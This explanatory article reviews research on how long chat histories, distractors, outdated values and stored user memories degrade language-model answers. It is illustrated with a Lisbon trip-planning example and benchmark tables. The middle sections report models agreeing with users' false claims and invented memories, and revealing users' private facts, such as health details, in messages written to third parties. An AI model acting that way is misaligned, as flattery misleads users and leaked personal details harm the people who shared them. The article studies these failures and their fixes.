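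The experiment needed another comparison because the researchers reran only the flagged turns. A model's replies vary by chance, so some of these turns would have produced a clean reply on the second attempt even with the original history. As an extreme case, suppose that every turn has the same 14.3% chance of a flag. Rerunning the 96 turns unchanged would then leave only about 14 flagged. The probability that chance alone would leave none flagged is less than one in two million, so the filler probably made a difference. To measure how much, the researchers would have had to rerun the same turns with the original history. They also didn't rerun the unflagged turns, so they couldn't have noticed any new errors that the filler caused.

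A more basic problem is that the filler couldn't supply the details the judge was looking for. A random Wikipedia passage is unlikely to contain a false claim about child narrators, so the model had nothing to carry over. If the new reply was worse in some other way, the judge would still have counted it as free of context pollution. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether long histories also cause other errors. A better replacement would be the original reply with only the mistake corrected, which would preserve its length, subject and style.

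The filler also made the history very strange. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies and called them "unrelated garbage text". Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on anything in its past replies because it treats it as its own. The apology also shows that the model could recognise the filler as useless, whereas a plausible mistake is harder to spot.

### Three kinds of error in the Lisbon chat

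Context pollution comes from the model's own replies, but a model can also misapply details from the user. Suppose the user in the Lisbon chat now wants a restaurant for their colleague Graça's retirement lunch. The search requires a price limit, and the history contains one, the €900 for the trip. That figure is a distractor, meaning text that resembles the information needed but doesn't answer the request. A model that fails to ignore it might divide €900 among the lunch guests.

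The user may also have changed the trip budget to €1,100. The Alfama hotel costs €380 for four nights, which leaves €720 for food. If the model outputs €520 instead, it has used the old budget.

A model might avoid restaurants that use nuts "because of Graça's allergy" when the user is the one with the allergy. Here the model reproduces the fact correctly but attaches it to the wrong person. It can also attribute its own ideas to the user, for example by mentioning "the rooftop terrace you asked for" when the model made up the terrace.

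These errors need different fixes, and researchers have studied them with separate tests. Removing the €900 from the history would stop the model from using it for the lunch. When the budget changes, the history needs to make clear which figure is current. It also needs to make clear that the allergy is the user's.

### Irrelevant text and lookalikes

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to questions and tasks from 11 existing tests. Some versions included an unrelated WildChat conversation, and others included an unrelated document. The hardest versions included a passage that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The researchers filtered out any additions that did help.

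The table shows some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Nothing added | Unrelated chat | Lookalike passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 87.7 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Difficult science questions | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Questions that draw on several documents | 84.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Simulated customer service for a shop | 74.8 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Questions that test for social bias | 94.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |

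An unrelated chat made almost no difference to the score on questions about documents but nearly halved the customer-service score. A lookalike passage hurt both scores badly, which is unsurprising for the document questions, where the model has to find evidence in the text.

Unrelated chats lowered the seven models' average scores by 16% to 29%, and lookalike passages lowered them by 30% to 81%. These averages are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most influence. The 81% drop was for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and much of it came from the customer-service task, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the model's drop would be about 45%.

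Lee and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to undermine a model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions. They cite Gemini's drop from 94.0 to 60.5 on the bias questions, but in their table the 60.5 is the score with the lookalike passage. Gemini scored 84.0 with an unrelated chat.

Lee and colleagues grouped the examples by how closely the added text resembled the question. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer additions did not lead to longer output, so the models seem to have written more because the added text looked relevant, rather than because there was more of it.

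The researchers also examined attention in a small Qwen3 model on simple counting questions. One question began with a cat and a dog, then added an irrelevant sentence about the probability that they had certain weights. The model put more attention on such sentences when it answered wrongly. This is consistent with the distractors causing the errors, but a model that was already having difficulty with a question might also spread its attention more widely across the text.

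Prompts designed to help the models use a large context did little. Reinforcement learning worked better, especially when the researchers also rewarded the model for quoting the useful part of the input in its reasoning. With unrelated chats, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 34.8 to 39.2 when the training rewarded only good answers, and to 40.8 with the extra reward. Some of this gain may be general improvement rather than resistance to distraction.

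### When the instructions are far away

A long stretch of irrelevant text can also separate the instructions from the question they apply to. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 198 difficult four-option science questions. Each question followed 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation, which was either ordinary chat or other quiz questions with answers. After ordinary chat, the instructions came right before the science question. With the quiz questions, they came either only at the start of the conversation or both there and right before the science question.

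The table gives accuracy in per cent after 64,000 tokens. The quiz questions here were on subjects such as law and history.

| Model | No history | Ordinary chat | Quiz, instructions only at start | Quiz, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1 | 39.2 | 20.5 | 41.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 38.4 | 19.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 45.8 | 35.5 | 51.0 |
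| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 53.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 35.2 | 31.5 | 34.5 |

Gemini Flash lost 73% of its accuracy when the instructions appeared only at the start. Its score of 12.8% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the model often failed to answer in the format the instructions asked for. Repeating the instructions recovered most of the loss, even though all the quiz questions were still there. Much of the apparent distraction in this test is therefore a failure to apply instructions given much earlier.

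The subject of the quiz questions also mattered. With the instructions only at the start, Gemini Flash scored 34.0 after science questions, far better than after law and history questions. Earlier text that resembles the new question is therefore not always harmful. The lookalike passages in Lee and colleagues' test competed with the real evidence, whereas science questions with correct answers are more examples of the same task.

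Ordinary chat hurt the models' performance less, but the instructions were close by in that condition, so distance can't explain the drop. Hankache and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the added text changes a model's answer mainly on questions where the model was already uncertain. The six models date from the GPT-4o period, so the size of the effect may be different today.

### Old values and their updates

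In psychology, proactive interference is when something a person learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a test of this for language models. The model reads a stream of entries, each giving a new value for one of up to 46 categories. For example, the values for "visual art" might be Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and finally seascape, with updates to other categories in between. The model must then give the latest value for every category.

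Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values per category:

accuracy ≈ a − b·ln(n),

where n is the number of values and a and b depend on the model. Each doubling of n therefore costs about the same number of percentage points, so going from 3 values to 6 does as much damage as going from 200 to 400. When the models answered wrongly, they mostly gave a value that a later entry had replaced. Accuracy also fell with more interference when Wang and Sun kept the length of the input constant, which is good evidence that the old values do harm apart from the length they add.

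Telling the models to forget the earlier values, or marking most of them as outdated, helped only slightly. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of being mixed, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then dropped abruptly to near zero.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models a similar test but asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. The models did much better on the first value, scoring 96% with 50 values and 25% with 300. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable tests, with new information disrupting old memories more than old memories disrupt new ones.

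When the models failed to give the latest value, they gave an earlier value from the same category 56.1% of the time, no value 42.5% of the time, and an invented value only 0.2% of the time. They mostly retained the information in the text but failed to identify which value was current.

Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well on the latest values as on the first. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, ranked first of the 39 models on the first values but 35th on the latest. Wang and Sun found that larger models handle old values better, while Chattaraj and Raj found hardly any relation with size, possibly because their sample included more models that use only some of their weights for each token.

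*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the problem to attention, which has no separate mechanism for switching off outdated entries. Each outdated entry takes some of the attention weight, as any added text does. If the latest value scores 3 points higher than each of the old ones, it gets 91% of the weight when there are 3 values in total, 29% when there are 50 and 6% when there are 300. A wider gap in scores would keep more of the weight on the latest value, and Claude Opus 4.5's results suggest that a model can learn one, so the lack of a separate mechanism does not make interference inevitable.

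These tests are much harder than keeping track of a holiday budget. With only 3 values in each of 46 categories, the models were right about 94% of the time, so a single change from €900 to €1,100 should rarely cause an error by itself. But in a real chat, unlike in the tests, the model may have worked out other figures from the old budget, such as the €520 for food, and the user corrects only the €900.

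### The wrong person, object or speaker

To use a fact correctly, a model also has to connect it with what it belongs to. The errors Chattaraj and Raj recorded give a rough idea of how often this fails. Only about 68 of the 9,753 wrong answers about the latest value (0.7%) came from a different category. A model picking a value at random from the 46 categories would have landed in the wrong one about 98% of the time.

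However, the values in this test made their categories obvious. "Harpsichord" is a musical instrument and not a landform, so a model could avoid mixing up the categories without remembering which label came with which word. In the Lisbon chat, €95 and €110 are both plausible prices for either hotel, and nuts could be a problem for either the user or Graça. We can therefore infer little about such cases from the 0.7%. A better test would describe several people with the same kinds of facts, such as allergies or dates, and swap the facts between them from one run to the next.

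Huang and colleagues describe two possible cases from real chats. In one, the user added a new location to a story, and the model confused it with an earlier one. In the other, the user asked GPT-5.2 to summarise an economics paper by Mian and Sufi, and the model attributed it to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who wrote a different paper. Huang and colleagues think the model had drawn on that other paper in its first reply.

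That is a plausible explanation, but the wrong names could also have come directly from the model's training. Without its earlier replies, the model named no authors, so it could not make the same mistake. The comparison would have been more informative if the user had asked who wrote the paper.

Confusion about speakers arises differently, because each message in the transcript carries a speaker label. In an extreme example of a model relying on that label, GPT-5.2 apologized for the filler that Huang and colleagues had inserted under "assistant".

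Experiments by Nam and colleagues on controversial claims showed that models respond to the difference between speakers, but did not show that they keep track of who said what. Researchers could test that by placing the same wish for a rooftop terrace in a user message in some runs and in a model reply in others, then counting how often the model later describes it as the user's request.

A summary can remove the label altogether. If it says only "nut allergy", the model that reads it can't tell whose allergy it is.

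### Which errors remain in a short conversation

Many of these errors appear after very little history. The UMAP code and the false claim about child narrators both led to errors within a turn or two. In Hankache and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 52.4% to 45.3% after 4,000 tokens of ordinary chat, the shortest history they tried. Accuracy was about the same after 64,000 tokens as after 4,000.

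Interference from old values depends on how many there are, so a brief chat in which the user changes the budget ten times could be harder for a model than a long one with a single change. A model could also confuse two people introduced in the same message, so it could mistakenly link Graça to the allergy in its first reply.

Distance from the instructions is a separate problem. When the quiz questions were on unrelated subjects and the instructions appeared only at the start, Gemini Flash's accuracy fell from 30.5% after 4,000 tokens to 18.0% after 16,000 and 12.8% after 64,000. Shortening the conversation or repeating the instructions would help in this case.

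Cutting the history helps with the other errors only if it removes the right detail. If a product kept only the last exchange, it might drop the €900 budget before the user asks about the retirement lunch, but it could also drop the allergy, which the model needs to choose the restaurant. The user can avoid both problems by giving a new price limit for the lunch and repeating that they themselves have a nut allergy.

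## Stored facts about a user applied to unrelated requests

A user can escape context pollution within one chat by starting another, but a memory feature can carry stored facts into the new one. Over-personalization is the use of such facts in replies that don't call for them. Suppose the Lisbon user starts a new chat in the autumn and asks for a seating plan for a meeting. The reply would be over-personalized if it used the stored allergy to seat the user away from the snack table.

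### How a remark becomes part of a later prompt

A memory feature extracts facts from a conversation, stores them, retrieves some or all of them when the user writes again, and inserts them into the model's input. Each of these steps can introduce a fact where it isn't relevant.

Memory systems mostly extract facts without being asked. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries unasked, and 35% of the users had health information in memory. The extracted statement is shorter than the original remark and may leave out why the user made it. For example, "I'm allergic to nuts, so which restaurants in Alfama are safe?" may become "The user has a nut allergy". If the software misreads who a message is about, it may record Graça's retirement as the user's.

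Stored facts go out of date, and the software may merge them. The €900 for one trip could remain on record for years as the user's travel budget. Merging can also produce a fact that the user never stated. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note an appointment date, mentions a booking code in another session, and later comes across a directory entry explaining that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. Each item reveals little by itself, but together they show that the user is attending counselling, where, and on what day. The software can combine them when it writes a record, updates one, or retrieves several for the same request.

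Many systems retrieve facts by similarity. They convert the new message and each stored fact into a list of numbers, compare the lists, and return the closest matches. The closest matches may still be poor, so a system that always returns five facts will return five for the seating plan even if none applies.

Other systems skip the selection. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write this simplest design as

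p = [M ‖ q],

where M is the full list of stored facts, q is the new message, and ‖ means that the software joins the two texts. The list usually goes into the system prompt, next to the developer's standing instructions. A model might therefore treat "The user has a nut allergy" as something to act on in every reply.

### What users find out of place

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Seven liked that the assistant kept information about their disability or body, because they didn't have to repeat it. One had mentioned using a wheelchair and later got suggestions for accessible outings without asking again.

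Assistants also used stored facts where participants didn't want them. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Whenever the assistant then suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the cap on the bottle, even when no caregiver was there. The participant gave up correcting it. Another participant did research for clients, and the assistant began to say that this participant worked for organisations they had only researched. That error probably arose at extraction, since the fact was already about the wrong person before the software reused it.

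The participant with the water bottle also used Gemini for nutrition advice, under a separate persona. When they asked in an ordinary chat where to go for dinner with a friend, Gemini responded that the place didn't fit their diet. They reacted, "I'm not asking the diet one!" They minded because they had deliberately kept the two kinds of conversation apart. A test that only checked whether the subjects matched would miss this problem, because diet is related to dinner.

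Five participants had the opposite problem, an assistant that ignored a physical limit they had described. One had discussed their muscular dystrophy with an assistant, but when they said they felt unwell, it advised them to get up and take a walk, a mistake that storing less information would not have prevented.

Participants judged a reused fact partly by its relevance. One also wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was using and why, while another said they wouldn't mind getting advice suited to themselves when asking for a friend. These differences show that the right use of a fact can depend on the person. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because the group was small and unusually experienced with technology, and the interviewer sometimes offered her own examples, such as an assistant that put her typing speed into unrelated emails.

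### Scores with and without memory

*OP-Bench* measures over-personalization with 1,700 test items for 20 users. It takes long conversations between pairs of people from an existing dataset and treats one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. These conversations are the basis for a profile of each user and for questions on the three types of over-personalization.

The 418 irrelevance questions have no need of personal facts. Most are about subjects outside the user's profile, and 100 are "baiting" questions that resemble something in it. Another 400 items test sycophancy, with false claims, one-sided moral judgements and invented memories for the model to accept or reject. The remaining 882 test repetition, using different questions about the same interest. The repetition score is

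S = 1 − s̄,

where s̄ is the average similarity between the replies, so a model that brings the same anecdote into every answer scores low. The three types count equally in the overall score, although repetition makes up more than half the items.

The researchers tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. They report that memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. The largest drop in their main table is 53.2%, but that table covers only four of the models.

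The next table gives results for GPT-4o mini. Higher is better in every column. The last column comes from a separate test of how well the model answered questions about past conversations.

| Memory system | Wholly irrelevant questions | Baiting questions | Overall | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94 | 99.60 | 83.10 | not reported |
| Simple retrieval | 77.61 | 59.00 | 55.96 | 48.72 |
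| Mem0 | 48.15 | 46.20 | 46.32 | 6.10 |
| MemU | 37.97 | 37.40 | 40.46 | 56.77 |
| MEMOS | 42.74 | 36.60 | 41.86 | 77.92 |

A model without memories can hardly fail the irrelevance questions, because it has no personal facts to insert. Its score of 99.94 is therefore expected, and comparing it with 37.97 adds little to what the lower score shows alone. The sycophancy items allow a fairer comparison, since a model can agree with a false claim whether or not it has memories. GPT-4o mini scored 81.00 on false factual claims without memory and 38.60 with simple retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly on invented memories in both conditions, scoring 26.40 without memory and 15.90 with simple retrieval.

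Better recall may come with more over-personalization. MEMOS answered far more questions about the past than simple retrieval did, but it also led to more over-personalization. Mem0 doesn't fit this pattern, because it answered fewer questions than simple retrieval and still led to more of it. Mem0's recall score is so low that the setup may have been at fault, but a system can still misuse facts without being good at recalling them.

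To find out why memories have so much influence, the researchers measured attention. In every type of task, the models put more than twice as much attention per token on the retrieved memories as on the user's question. This fits the idea that memories crowd out the question but, as with diagonal attention, the measurement alone doesn't establish the cause.

The retrieval results suggest an earlier cause. When a question had nothing to do with the user's past, the memory systems still returned many entries, most of them with low similarity to the question. A similarity cut-off would remove those, but it would help less with the baiting questions, for which MemU returned entries with an average similarity of around 80%.

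### Whether misuse is the price of useful memory

Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a system prompt with 4 to 16 facts about an invented user. In 200 of their test items, the question concerns one area of life, such as health, and the prompt includes irrelevant facts from another, such as education. If such a fact inappropriately influences the answer, they call it cross-domain leakage. An LLM judge rated the influence in each reply from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as a failure. A model failed an item if any of its three replies failed.

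The median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 4%, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B the highest, at 91%.

These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of facts and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also caused failures in models outside the search. Counting the worst of three replies raises the rate further. If each reply failed independently, a failure rate of 53% per item would mean about 22% per reply.

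When the researchers randomly swapped the lists of facts between items, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer. Most of the leakage therefore depended on particular pairings, often ones where a fact and a question shared a theme or a phrase. The models also repeatedly applied the user's characteristics to somebody else in the question, as if Graça had the user's nut allergy. These items had an average failure rate of 45.1%.

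A further 100 items required the model to use stored facts. GPT-4o had one of the lowest leakage rates (13%) but failed 53% of these items, so it may have leaked little because it rarely used stored facts at all. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked on 18% of the leakage items and failed only 2% of the items that required stored facts. Across all the models, the two failure rates were only weakly correlated (−0.38, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off). The better models can evidently use relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones fairly well, at least with a short list of facts.

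### Wrong answers to factual questions

A user's profile can also make a model get facts wrong. By the definition in *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a model makes a personalization-induced error when it answers a question incorrectly with the user's information but correctly without it. For example, if a user once wrote that Porto is the capital of Portugal, a model that normally answers "Lisbon" might answer "Porto" when this user asks.

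Sun and colleagues explain these errors by what they call entanglement. Inside the model, a long list of numbers represents the text at each position. Let h(x) be this representation without the user's history. The history shifts it by

v_u = h(x, u) − h(x).

The researchers argue that adapting to the user shifts the model's internal representations partly along the direction that carries the factual answer, and so interferes with that answer. A shift at right angles to that direction would leave the answer unchanged. As evidence, they compared replies written with and without the history, and found that the internal representations differed more when the personalised reply was wrong than when it was right.

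That comparison is weak support because a wrong reply and a right one contain different words, so their representations would differ anyway. The shift v_u also covers any difference the history makes. The same measurements would fit a simpler explanation, which is that the model repeated a false statement from its input.

Their remedy, FPPS, works on the same representations. It first finds the layer of the model where the history most affects the probability of the correct answer. A simple classifier then estimates the probability p̂ that the history is distorting a fact. In the strictest version, the corrected representation is

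h̃ = h(x, u) − v_u if p̂ ≥ τ, and h(x, u) otherwise,

where τ is a threshold. Above the threshold, this removes the effect of the history at that point altogether. Softer versions shift the representation part of the way, towards the pattern typical of correct factual answers. Success with the strict version would show that the history caused the errors, but not that overlapping directions did.

To test FPPS, the researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 questions for 500 users, half requiring the user's history and half purely factual. They report that FPPS raised the mean of the two scores by an average of more than 50% across three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and four ways of personalising them. The method needs access to the model's internal representations, so a company could apply it to its own model, but a developer who only receives text from that model could not.

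Sun and colleagues also simulated people who learn from a personalised assistant. Models with one or three billion parameters played the students, and larger models taught them the answers to 100 questions. When the teachers had the user's history, the students' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average than with ordinary teachers (p = 0.016). A real student might check a surprising answer elsewhere, so the effect on people may differ in size.

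### Personal facts in messages to others

When a model writes an email for the user, a stored fact can reach somebody else. Privacy researchers often analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Taheri and colleagues explain that these norms depend on the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions under which it is shared. The Lisbon user would want the model to mention the allergy in a message to a restaurant but not in a message to a letting agent, even though the allergy is no secret.

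In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) based a test on the theory. They invented 10 people with an average of 147 stored facts each, and had models write messages on their behalf in about 45 situations. One of the people, Douglas Perry, earns $72,000 a year and has mild high blood pressure. His financial adviser needs to know his income but not his blood pressure, and the reverse is true of his doctor.

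Marking by hand which facts belonged in which message would have taken too long, so the researchers used GPT-5. It labelled each combination in three roles, as a person with a strict, a moderate and a relaxed attitude to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This limits the test to fairly clear cases. It may also favour GPT-5, which was one of the models tested.

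Each model wrote every message five times. The table shows the percentage of facts that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, and the percentage of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Revealed improperly | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.82 | 43.95 |
| GPT-5 | 25.08 | 56.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.44 | 59.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.14 | 57.63 |

The 69% for Qwen3 includes every fact it revealed improperly at least once across dozens of messages, each written five times, so it is not the share of messages that contained an improper fact. GPT-4o revealed the fewest facts improperly, but it also left out the most facts that recipients needed. GPT-5 included almost as many necessary facts as Qwen3 and revealed far fewer improperly, so revealing less does not always make the messages less useful. The models usually chose the right area, such as finance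 for the adviser, but struggled to decide which details within it the recipient needed.

When GPT-5 wrote each message once, its leak rate grew from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. This rate can't fall as tasks are added, because a leaked fact still counts as leaked after every later task, so the growth doesn't show that the model became less careful. It does reflect the user's exposure, because a landlord who has read the email still knows the fact.

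When GPT-5 made five attempts at every message, its leak rate reached 25.1%. If each attempt had exposed an independent 9.6% of the facts, the total would have been about 40%, so some facts must have leaked repeatedly. Others leaked only in certain attempts, so checking one draft of a message would not show what the next might reveal.

CIMemories supplies the facts ready-made, whereas Yang and colleagues had memory systems build their own records from earlier sessions. In their 288 invented cases, no single session revealed the sensitive fact, and the final task didn't require it. A small Qwen model wrote the replies and was told not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. Its replies revealed the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when its input contained the full transcripts. Memory systems may reveal less partly because they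 lose information, since one supplied all the necessary details in only about 60% of trials.

These tests count only what a message states. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that a stored fact can also shape a reply that never mentions it. A judge that looks for the fact in the text would miss this influence, just as it would miss the omission of the marzipan joke from Graça's poem.

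### Filtering and sorting the facts

The most obvious remedy is to insert only the facts that resemble the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried raising the required similarity from 0% to 60%. Average leakage fell from 50% to 0%, but failures on the items that needed stored facts rose from 20% to 97%. At the 60% threshold, the models had almost no useful facts left. Having another model choose the facts lowered leakage from 50% to 31% and raised failures on the items that needed them from 19% to 27%.

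In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept all the facts but grouped them under headings such as "Health", "Finance" and "Schedule" instead of giving the model one long list. In tests of seven models on PersistBench, eleven fixed headings reduced leakage by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The reduction was 8.8 points when the model that sorted the facts could add its own headings, such as "Family". Subheadings helped less (4.2 points), perhaps because the benefit comes mainly from keeping broad areas of life apart.

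The average leakage rate was 56.2% with a plain list and still about 47% with the best layout. Flexible headings slightly reduced failures on items where memories were useful, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Filtering with a similarity threshold of 50% lowered leakage much further, to 24.4%, but raised those failures to 71.3%.

Sorting stored facts under headings barely reduced sycophancy. On the PersistBench items where a user's stored beliefs should not affect the answer, the average failure rate fell from 96.5% to around 95%. Headings may separate health from work, but a belief about work is still under the relevant heading when the user asks about work. Sorting also helps less when a fact belongs to several areas, such as a user's diet when they ask about dinner with a friend. The lists had at most 16 facts, fewer than a product might collect over a year.

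Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced their misuse but also suppressed useful personalisation. They got a better balance with a prompt that told the model to sort facts into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones, and not to treat the user's opinions as truth. They produced this prompt with an automatic method that revised the wording based on failed replies.

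Users could set some limits themselves. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants wanted to switch off unsolicited warnings about disability benefits and keep everything else. However, four of the eight participants who discussed choosing what the assistant should store message by message didn't want to do so. Broader controls over which facts apply where, and for how long, would take less effort, but they would still depend on the software recognising what a new request is about.

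### Training models to be selective

*It Takes Two* (2026) trains the model itself to judge which facts belong in a message. The method, SelfCI, uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that has extra information. For each training task, the model receives labels saying which facts are appropriate, and writes reasons for them. Two copies of the model then act as teachers. One reads the reasons for including the appropriate facts, and the other reads the reasons for leaving out the rest. The student reads neither, and training brings its predictions closer to both teachers by minimising

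λ·KL(π ‖ π_allow) + (1 − λ)·KL(π ‖ π_disallow).

Here π is the student's distribution over the next token, π_allow and π_disallow are the teachers' distributions, and KL measures how far the student's differs from each. The weight λ sets the balance between completeness and discretion. The best the student can do is a distribution proportional to

π_allow^λ · π_disallow^(1−λ),

which favours tokens that both teachers find acceptable. Suppose the student is writing to Douglas Perry's financial adviser and could mention his blood pressure next. If the first teacher gives this a probability of 20% and the second 1%, the student's target with λ = 0.5 is about 5%. A simple average would be 10.5%. The objection of one teacher therefore counts for more than it would in an average, without ruling the token out.

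The researchers trained seven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on synthetic assistant tasks. They report that SelfCI was better than reinforcement learning with a single score at including the necessary facts while leaving out the rest. The benefit extended to tests with tool-using assistants and with accumulated private information. But all the models were small, and the training relied on clear labels. A user who objects to diet advice in one chat and wants it in another would be harder to learn from, because no general label fits both.

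Further training can also make a model less selective. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 3,000 invented requests to an office assistant. In one version of the data, the assistant used whatever emails and files seemed relevant without asking. In the other, it asked for permission first. Neither version contained an improper disclosure. Training on the version without permission requests lowered accuracy by an average of 15% on CIMemories and by 70.2% on a test of assistants that use tools. Training on the other version lowered accuracy by less than 1.5%.

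Training on real customer-support conversations had a similar effect on two models. Accuracy on the tool-use test fell by 17.1% for GPT-4o mini and 18.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, while their scores on a general safety test changed by at most 2%. A company that adapts a model for its own support desk could therefore make the model worse at judging when to use personal facts, and see nothing unusual in the standard safety results.

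## Conversations longer than those a model was trained on

Suppose the Lisbon user keeps the same chat open for a year instead of relying on a memory feature, plans other trips in it, and then asks about the Alfama hotel again. By then the transcript may be far longer than any conversation the model was trained on, which would make its length out-of-distribution even if every message is ordinary.

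### Unfamiliar distances between tokens

A model needs to know the order of its tokens as well as their content. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which treats each query and key as a set of number pairs and rotates them. For a token at position m, pair i turns by the angle m·θ_i, where

θ_i = 10,000^(−2i/d), for i = 0, …, d/2 − 1,

and d is the number of values in the query. Since queries and keys rotate in the same way, the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are and not on where they stand in the text.

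With d = 128, the fastest pair turns by 57° per token and the slowest by less than 0.01°. In training texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair never turns by more than 27°. For two tokens 32,768 positions apart, it turns by 217°, which is outside that range, so the model's scores at that distance may be meaningless. Long distances are also rare in training texts. A text of 4,096 tokens has 4,095 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair 4,095 positions apart.

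Developers can extend the length of text a model can handle without training a new model. Positional interpolation, which Shouyuan Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, divides every position by a constant. Dividing by eight fits 32,768 tokens into the range of angles that the model learned on 4,096. The fastest-rotating pair of dimensions then turns by only about 7° from one token to the next, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, so developers usually then train the model further on long texts. A later method, YaRN, compresses the angles of the slow pairs and leaves the fast ones almost unchanged.

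After such a change, the model can process a long input without its output breaking down. But it still has to find the few relevant tokens among many more irrelevant ones, and it doesn't learn to do that just from having position angles in the range used in training. The size of a context window is therefore a poor guide to how well a model answers when the window is nearly full.

### How attention thins out

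Consider a single attention head in which one relevant token scores g points higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens. Its share of the attention is

a = e^g / (e^g + n − 1).

With a gap of 8, the token gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000. For the token to keep 75%, the gap would have to grow by about 2.3 points (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the text became ten times as long. Training only on short texts doesn't require a model to produce this wider gap.

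Real models offset this in several ways. Training on long texts can widen the gap, and a model with many heads and layers doesn't depend on a single weighted average. Some models multiply the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length. If the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens, it is 5/3 at 100,000. That turns a gap of 8 into 13.3 and gives the relevant token 86% of the weight. YaRN includes a milder adjustment of this type. Google's Gemma 3 12B limits five of every six layers to the latest 1,024 tokens, so n stays small in those layers.

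Multiplying all the scores by a common factor can't make the relevant token outweigh another token with the same score. If an outdated hotel price also scores 8, the current price drops from 75% to 43% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, and no common factor can raise it above 50%. Without the outdated price, it would take almost 3,000 more irrelevant tokens to lower the weight that far. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a paper on attention and retrieval, makes this contrast in its title.

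### Whether short training dialogues are to blame

Chat models may also do worse in long conversations because their training included few of them, though there is little direct evidence for this. Dialogues in public collections are mostly short. *DIALONG* (Bianchi, Aslan and Saito, 2026) lists one collection with an average of 15 messages per dialogue and another with 53, or roughly 1,200 tokens. Real chats may not be much longer. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) cites an average of 16 turns from a 2023 analysis of ChatGPT users. These figures don't show what companies train on now.

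In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used small, controlled training sets to train models to transform strings of exactly four letters, for example by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The models did very well with four letters but failed with three or five, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Most of these models were small and trained from scratch, but Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B showed similar trends after further training on the task. This is an extreme case because every training string had the same length, whereas ordinary chat training includes conversations of many lengths.

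Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, give a clearer account of one such failure. Recurrent models don't look back at the whole text as transformers do. They compress it into a state of fixed size, which each new token x_t updates:

h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t.

A recurrent model can process text of any length, but its predictions often get much worse beyond the training length. In a small model trained on 2,048 tokens, the spread of values in the state almost doubled between tokens 2,048 and 8,192, so the model was predicting from states that had not occurred in training.

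To measure how much the distant past affected a prediction, the researchers compared the model's probabilities q given the whole text with those given only the text from position t onwards:

E(t) = ½ · Σ_x | q(x | whole text) − q(x | text from t) |.

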